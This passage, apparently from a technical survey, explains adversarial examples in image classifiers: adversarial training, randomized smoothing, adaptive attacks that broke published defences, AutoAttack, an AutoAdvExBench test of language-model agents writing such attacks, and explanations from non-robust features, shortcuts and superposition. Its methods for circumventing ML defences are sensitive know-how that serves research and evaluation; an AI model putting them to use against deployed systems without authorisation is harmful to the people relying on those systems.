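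The method works only if the seven steps find something close to the worst change, which isn't guaranteed. The loss has many peaks within the budget, and the search climbs the nearest one. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, so it hardly mattered which one the search found. They conjectured from this that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients, though they could not rule out a few isolated higher peaks.

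The 2014 version of adversarial training was not enough because it used one-step attacks. When the allowed perturbation was large, networks trained this way learned to handle only the narrow set of images that such attacks produce, and had no resistance to PGD, which takes repeated steps.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Mądry and colleagues called these results "far from satisfactory" but thought larger networks would do better. They also invited others to attack their models. On MNIST, a much easier dataset, the network was 89.3% accurate against their strongest attack.

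Athalye and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models and lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. Bunzel found that this loss of accuracy has shrunk over the years but remains substantial, especially on harder image datasets.

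### Randomized smoothing

Certificates do not depend on how strong the known attacks are, but in 2019 the methods for calculating exact certificates did not scale to large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided this problem by treating the network as a black box.

Their method adds random noise to a photograph many times, asks the network to classify every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, and its standard deviation is σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

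R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

Take σ = 0.5, and suppose that at least 90% of noisy copies would be labelled "cat". In the worst case the remaining 10% all go to one runner-up. The radius is then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof rests on overlap. Changing the photograph by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but most of the new cloud lies where the old one did, so the vote cannot swing very far. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose the most votes while still giving "cat" 90% before the shift. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its share of "cat" votes after the shift is

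Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ / σ).

A change of length 0.3 therefore leaves "cat" with at least 75% of the vote, and a change of 0.64 could reduce that to 50%, where "cat" may lose. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone are not enough to guarantee a larger radius.

Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the user estimates it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 1.91. Certifying a larger radius therefore takes much more computation for every photograph. Even then, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

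Smoothing was the first certified defence to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% of images were both labelled correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, that certified share was 12%, and the noise needed to certify that far cut accuracy on unaltered images to 44%.

These radii are small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 0.64, the certified radius, moves each value by only 0.0017 if it is spread evenly over all of them. That is 0.42 of a brightness step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Nobody would notice if the whole photograph were one step brighter, yet that change has length 1.52, more than twice the certified radius. An attacker allowed to change each value by up to 8/255, a common limit, could make a change of length 12.2.

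A certificate also doesn't cover changes that its measure of size handles badly, such as a rotation, a sticker or a different camera. It guarantees that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, cites a "Shadow Attack" on certified defences. Such an attack cannot invalidate a correct proof, so it has to exploit something the proof does not cover. The proof also depends on the program that carries it out being correct, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a recent test found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

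### Adaptive attacks on thirteen more defences

Most designers could not prove that their defences worked, but they tested them more carefully after 2018. An adaptive attack is built with knowledge of the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any new defences had been tested against one in 2017, but nearly all had by 2020.

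Tests of defences had improved but were still inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to represent different ideas, and broke all of them using only known techniques. Many designers had tested their defences with attacks that had broken earlier ones, but had not adapted those attacks to the new defences.

The defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers wanted the network's output to jump as the input changed, so that attackers would have no useful gradient to follow. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss around an image resembled many tiny plateaus, so the gradient at a single point did not indicate the overall slope. At each step of their attack, they averaged the gradient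 over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%, so the defence had removed the robustness gained from adversarial training.

Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the network's scores moved unusually far. It reportedly caught 71.4% of them. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because they either stop just across the decision boundary, where noise readily changes the answer, or make the network abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary photograph from another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched the photograph's. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images.

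Some defences had faults that took almost no effort to exploit. One relied on so much internal randomness that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the model got it wrong.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their conclusion was about testing, and they did not dismiss the ideas behind the defences, some of which might help if designed and tested properly.

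### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Few people had the skill or time to design an attack for every new paper. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed test that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein traced many inflated results to two weaknesses in how people used PGD.

The first was the fixed step size, which the tester had to guess. AutoAttack's version starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

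The second was the usual loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident, as in defensive distillation. In one of their attacks, Croce and Hein replaced this loss with a ratio. For a correctly classified image, the ratio is the top score's lead over the second, divided by its lead over the third. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, it is 4/8, or 0.5. If a defence multiplies all its scores by 100, the ratio is still 0.5, so inflating the scores no longer protects it. The attacker tries to push the ratio below zero, where the label changes.

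AutoAttack runs PGD once with each loss, then adds an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. It also includes Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes without using gradients, so it is useful against defences that hide the gradient. Croce and Hein used it to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported in all but one case, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

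Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later that year it became the basis of the public ranking RobustBench. Croce and colleagues restrict the ranking to defences that AutoAttack can test fairly. A network must have usable gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and not run an optimisation on each input. These rules exclude many of the designs that had misled people before. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the ranking also shows the lower accuracy under that attack. By 2022 the ranking covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

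A fixed test still misses some weaknesses. Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also describes how defences that clean images with diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, failed in 2025 once attackers calculated the gradient correctly. PixelDefend had failed in a similar way seven years earlier.

### Sixteen thousand papers and an automated attacker

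Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had reached 13,697 entries by September 2025. A continuation hosted by Waseda University had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026, for a total of 16,503. An automatic classifier selects the new entries broadly, and many of them concern corrupted training data or hostile instructions to language models, so the total overstates the research on altered images.

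Much of this work is hard to check. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found 211 distinct defences with public code. After a few hours' effort on each, they could run the code for only 46 papers. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. From the 46 papers they took 51 working defences and used them to test whether a language model could do what Tramèr and colleagues had said could not be automated.

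The model received the defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images to fool the defence. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its accuracy on the unaltered images. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. It got 31 running in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22 of them, but a one-step attack worked on only 13. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the agent never managed to fix it, a skill human attackers had developed since 2016.

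Agents did much better on 24 defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of these, but far fewer of the real ones. Old software caused much of the difficulty, since no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library.

These scores are for models from early 2025 and are probably well below what agents can do at the end of 2026. Carlini and colleagues noted that scores on a standard test of fixing real software had already risen from 4% to 55% in less than a year. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so even an agent that usually fails could help screen new defences before anyone relies on them.

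## 2017 to 2022: networks that rely on the wrong features

In 2017 most researchers treated adversarial examples as a fault that better training would remove. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight points, although many had expected it to raise accuracy because it trains a network on the most confusing version of every photograph. Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then proposed one explanation for both the vulnerability and the lost accuracy. Training leads a network to use any pattern that predicts the label. Some of these patterns are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them, and a network that stops using them loses the accuracy they provided.

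### Ten thousand weak clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) developed this idea using an invented task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. A classifier has to infer each example's label y, which is +1 or −1, from a list of numbers. The first number is a stable clue, which equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. The other numbers are weak clues. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0.03y and variance 1. The sign of a single weak clue matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

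Averaging the weak clues makes them far more useful. The average still has a mean of 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. Training for accuracy alone favours the average over the stable clue.

Suppose an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.06, which is small next to a weak clue's standard deviation of 1. The attacker can then move the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, making the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift reduces a stable clue of 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the stable clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

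No classifier can do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean error rate on this task is e, its robust accuracy is at most

e × p / (1 − p),

where p is the share of examples in which the stable clue is right. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%.

The reason is that some attacked examples look exactly like ordinary examples of the opposite class. When an attacked example has a correct stable clue, that clue points to its true class while its weak clues point to the other class. An unaltered example of the other class looks the same if its stable clue is wrong. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Unaltered examples with a wrong stable clue make up 5% of the total, so a classifier with 1% clean error can fail on at most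 a fifth of them. It can therefore succeed on at most a fifth of the attacked examples whose stable clue is right. These make up 95% of attacked examples, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

Real photographs may not resemble this task, though some findings are consistent with it. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they were plentiful. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller changes could fool the more accurate ones. For one type of attack, its fitted curve implies that the change needed to fool a network is about two thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. But the networks also differed in design, so the comparison cannot show that higher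 accuracy caused the weakness.

An obvious objection is that people recognise photographs well and are not fooled by tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. The proof shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not how much of the accuracy lost in practice is unavoidable. Bunzel's finding that the loss has shrunk over the years suggests that at least part of it was avoidable.

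### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for weak clues in real photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale each feature so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

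average of y × f(x) > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

average of [ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs, but not once an attacker has altered them. The average of the 10,000 weak clues is an example, because the attacker can change its usual value from 0.03y to −0.03y, which favors the wrong label.

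Nobody has a list of the features in CIFAR-10, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to filter them. For each training photograph, say of a cat, they started from an unrelated photograph and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last layer before the scores gave nearly the same outputs as it did for the cat. They labelled the result "cat". The rebuilt image should contain the cat features that the adversarially trained network uses, and nothing else that predicts "cat". They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images by the ordinary method. As a check, they also rebuilt the training set with an ordinary network as the filter.

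| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

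Changing only the data made ordinary training produce some robustness, so the data are partly responsible for the weakness. But at the larger budget, adversarial training on the original photographs produced more than three times as much, so most of that robustness did not carry over to ordinary training on the changed data.

In another experiment, the visible content of the training images did not help the network learn the correct classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look like mistakes. The chosen class was random in one version and always the next class in the list in another, so that birds were labeled "cat" and cats were labeled "deer". The team then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary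 photographs with the correct labels.

The network scored 63.3% after training on the random labels and 43.7% after training on the shifted ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted labels provide the stronger evidence. All the training images labelled "cat" were photographs of birds, so a network that learned from their visible content would call birds cats and cats deer, and would score close to zero on the test. To recognise real cats, the network had to learn from the faint patterns that the attack had added to the birds, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

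Gabriel Goh pointed out that with random labels, the alterations could also add a little visible information about the new class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but replied that the shifted labels rule this out, because the visible content then consistently points to the wrong answer. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace argued that the new network might be copying the network used for the attack. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the result held for networks of different designs, and that copying could produce a network that works on real photographs only if the copied patterns were useful.

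Non-robust features would also explain transfer, because networks that learn from similar photographs should find the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the shifted labels. The more a kind learned from them, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled it.

A network may not be wrong to use such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concludes that the patterns are useful for predicting labels and do not come merely from overfitting, even though people cannot recognise them. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM in *Malevolent Machine Learning* that losing accuracy by giving them up is not necessarily bad. If people want a network to recognise images as they do, the lower accuracy may be more realistic.

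### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

A standard attack that gets a network to classify a dog as a plane may turn the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes an attack that avoids adding such genuine clues. It changes the image so that the attacked network's prediction moves towards the wrong class, while the predictions of ten other networks trained on the same task move towards the right one.

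With a budget of 8/255, the resulting images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8%. With the standard attack, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on his images gave the correct label for only 2.5% of ordinary test photographs and the shifted label for 75.9%. The network had learned from the visible content, so his alterations contained almost nothing useful about real photographs.

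When Nakkiran used the standard attack, the new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time, so visible content had the stronger influence. When the attack's changes were limited by Euclidean distance, the network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one, 33.2% to 27.3%. A network can therefore learn something from faint patterns alone, but it does not always rely on them more than on visible content.

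Nakkiran also built a task with no brittle patterns to exploit. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 were then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. To fit a black image labelled "white" among correctly labelled black ones, a network's output must change sharply between similar images (a large Lipschitz constant), so small changes to an image can have large effects.

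Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing bugs such as overfitting would not be enough, not that every adversarial example comes from useful features. Nakkiran's results support this more limited claim. They also strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since the examples that taught a new network nothing did not transfer either. An attacker who can't see the network may have to rely on transfer, but one with full access can exploit both features and bugs.

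### Texture and shape

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but fails under the conditions that matter. Some shortcuts depend on features that are easy to see, such as an animal's skin.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) found that a standard ResNet-50 relies more on texture than on shape. Researchers had commonly thought that image networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The test images gave one object the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and the ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

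A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the modified network was trained and tested on these pictures, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%.

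A standard ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, so its design had not forced it to rely on texture. It also handled almost every kind of distortion tested better, except blurring. Training on both sets of pictures and then fine-tuning on the originals raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 76.13% to 76.72%. Changing what a network relies on therefore does not always reduce accuracy, at least when the aim is to handle distortions rather than attacks.

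Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the mixed images were an unfair test. The added surface texture often contained pieces of shape, and it covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% when a filter smoothed the texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts of the object. They concluded that the network depends mainly on local shape. However, by their own measures, the filter left about half the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The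 network may have lost more accuracy with the 6 × 6 shuffle partly because that shuffle removed more information.

The comparison with people avoids this problem because people and networks saw the same images. People kept 98% of their accuracy without texture and 76% after the finer shuffle, so ResNet-50 depended more on small local patterns than people did. Better training narrowed the gap. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, and a version of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, kept 76%. Networks also relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images.

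### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

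The high score owed much to a difference in pneumonia rates between the two institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. More than nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, while about four in five of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the X-rays and rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scored 0.861. The X-rays contained the information needed to learn this rule, since another network trained to identify their source was right more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia detector scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone.

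Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by selecting groups of patients that differed only in their pneumonia rates. When the rate was 5% at both institutions that had supplied the training data, the detector did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from those institutions. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the detector's score on new X-rays from the two rose, but its score in Indiana did not improve. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the Indiana score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885, all below the 0.931 at the training institutions.

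Systems that detect COVID-19 from X-rays had the same weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined several that seemed accurate and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. If the positive X-rays come from one source and the negative ones from another, anything that identifies the source predicts the diagnosis. The researchers also warn that testing a system on outside data is not enough to rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut might work there too.

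Researchers can find shortcuts by checking whether an irrelevant property of the images predicts the diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this with networks built to detect a single property, such as sharpness. In COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast each distinguished patients with COVID-19 from the rest. The same check found no such shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. A review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason and notes that adding data does not necessarily help.

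### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

The hospital data favoured a bad rule, but sometimes the data do not favour any particular rule, and chance decides which one a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They trained the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only the random choices made during training. Accuracy hardly varied on the standard test, but it varied much more on distorted photographs and on eye images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer who chooses between such networks by their standard test scores leaves their behaviour under those conditions to chance.

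Nakkiran describes an extreme case in an objection to Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the images the data source can produce and differs only on altered ones. A network can't learn which of the two to use by training on more data from that source.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such an ambiguity in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*. They spread out the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image and filled the gaps with constant values. Because the filler is the same in every image, it predicts nothing about the label, and training doesn't teach the network how to respond if it changes. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, which Bai and colleagues attribute to easier optimisation. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero. When they reset the filler to its original values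 after the attack, accuracy returned to 86.25%, so the attack had worked mainly by changing the filler.

The experiment shows that an attack can succeed without exploiting a useful feature. It does not show that the filler made the network much weaker, because the ordinary network scored only 0.01% under the same attack. Resetting the filler is also not a proven defence, because the attack was not designed to get around it. An attack designed to do so might have concentrated on the real pixels instead.

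### Features that share directions

Another explanation is how a network stores features. A layer with 100 outputs can represent at most 100 features as directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have outputs by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well as long as only a few features are active at once.

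If each feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary images most of the strengths are zero, so the interference is small. But an attacker can change many features slightly at the same time. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.05. This adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading for feature j, ten times as much as raising feature j itself by 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with weights instead of overlaps.

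Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They began with an artificial task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change. Small networks had to pass evidence about many classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The changes that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. Their cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, while random changes scored 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

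Overlap also explained why attacks transferred between networks on this task. When the clues for different classes were unrelated, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The evidence from image networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the final scores of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and measured how well the overlap between classes in that layer predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, one for each class, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have at least ten dimensions in their last layer and still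 fail under attack, so overlap there is unlikely to be the main cause. Interference in earlier layers might matter more. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every vulnerable network has it.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the main cause could be superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In small networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, vulnerability generally rose with overlap, and adversarial training reduced both. They had no direct way to measure overlap in a real ResNet-18, so they trained a second network to describe each layer's output as a combination of a few features. Its descriptions were more accurate for robust versions of the ResNet. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause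 other than reduced overlap, but adversarial training should also make a network discard non-robust features, and a network with fewer features may be easier to describe.

### Where the explanations conflict

If the weakness comes from patterns in the photographs, a wider network trained on the same photographs should learn the same brittle patterns. Making it robust would require changing the data or the training objective, possibly with some loss of accuracy. If the weakness comes from interference, a network with enough room could keep all its features and store them with less overlap. Extra width alone has not been enough so far, since the ordinary WideResNet failed completely under attack. It might have used the extra room to store more features instead of separating the ones it had.

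The experiment with shifted labels does not show which explanation is right, because both can account for the 43.7%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attack activates interfering combinations of useful features inside the network, so the altered images still carry something useful. A new network could learn from this if it arranged its features similarly, and Stevinson and colleagues found that correlated data can produce similar arrangements.

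They make different predictions about regularisation. In Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, a stronger penalty on complexity increased the change needed to fool them. Stevinson and colleagues applied a stronger penalty on large weights to a CIFAR-10 network, which reduced the effective dimensions of its features from 29 to 6. The correlation between feature overlap and the attack's effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They take this to suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability. But the correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks and doesn't show how large a change they need. A direct test would have to measure whether smaller changes now succeed.

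Adversarial training can protect a network against tiny changes to its input without stopping it from relying on shortcuts. The letters that mark left and right on an X-ray helped Zech and colleagues' network identify the hospital, and a change of 8/255 per pixel would hardly affect them. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, such a clue can be a robust feature. Adversarial training could therefore leave a disease detector relying on the hospital, or even increase that reliance by stopping the detector from using fainter signs of disease. According to Communications of the ACM, a team led by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen found a related problem in which a network makes the same prediction for completely different images, and adversarially trained networks seem more prone to it.

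## 2018 to 2026: mathematical explanations of instability

At the start of 2018, the leading explanations of adversarial examples were that networks are too close to linear, or that their class boundaries are tilted too close to real images. Neither explanation settled whether someone could build an accurate network without the weakness. Mathematicians then began to study what must be true of every classifier, or of every classifier of a given size. Their theorems hold regardless of how the classifier is trained, but they rely on assumptions that real photographs may not satisfy.

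### Errors close to almost every point

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) replaced photographs with a task whose geometry is known exactly. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the network has to decide which. The spheres have many dimensions, just as a photograph has many pixel values. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, a classifier that measures the distance from the centre and sets its threshold at 1.15 never makes a mistake, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it.

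Trained networks did extremely well on random points. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) reports that one network made no errors on 20 million of them. But *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes that even on this simple task, state-of-the-art networks had adversarial examples at most points.

Gilmer and colleagues proved a link between the share of points that a model gets wrong and the average distance from a point to the nearest error. On a globe, errors covering 1% of the surface could all lie in a cap around the North Pole that reaches down only to latitude 78.5°, far from anyone on the equator. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down to latitude 2.4°, because nearly all of the surface lies within a few degrees of the equator. On a sphere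 of radius 1, a typical point is then about 0.04 from an error, while two random points are usually about 1.41 apart.

A single cap is the best case for the classifier because, by the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, any other region of the same size has at least as many points close to it. The distance from a typical point to the nearest error grows only slowly as the error rate falls. At one error per million points, it is still only about 0.09, well short of the 0.15 that the perfect classifier can withstand.

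In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers whose inputs lie on a unit sphere. If all classes but one cover at least half of the sphere, then in 3,072 dimensions at most about 0.3% of it is more than 0.05 away from them, whatever the shape of the boundary. The remaining class could still be safe if all its real examples lay inside that 0.3%, so the theorem assumes that the examples are not too concentrated. A similar theorem covers the cube of all possible images, but its bound is weak for attacks that limit how much any one value can change, usually to 8/255.

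The main doubt is whether photographs meet these conditions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes related theorems for spheres, balls and cubes, which assume that points are spread evenly. A random point in the cube of possible images looks like television static, and photographs occupy only a tiny part of that cube. If the photographs of one class vary in about 20 independent ways, a sphere with 20 dimensions may be a better comparison. On that sphere, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches down only to latitude 30°, so typical points are much farther from the errors. But this comparison covers only changes that turn one realistic photograph into another, and many attacks produce images that no camera would capture.

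Human vision remains a strong but not conclusive objection to the claim that instability is inevitable. People make some mistakes on the same high-dimensional images, yet they seem to resist tiny changes. However, researchers can't calculate the gradient of a person's visual system, so they have mostly tested people on changes designed to fool networks rather than people.

High dimension makes a classifier's errors on the two spheres easy to reach, but a robust classifier is still possible. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that counts the training points within a distance slightly above 1.41 of a new point. Two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from points on the inner sphere and 1.84 from others on its own. The count therefore separates the spheres with almost no errors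 on ordinary or attacked points.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the model's Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of +1, and any score above zero means "cat". Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its score can change per unit of change in the input. If L is 2, a change to the photograph must have a length of at least 0.5 to alter the answer. If L is 50, a change of length 0.02 might be enough.

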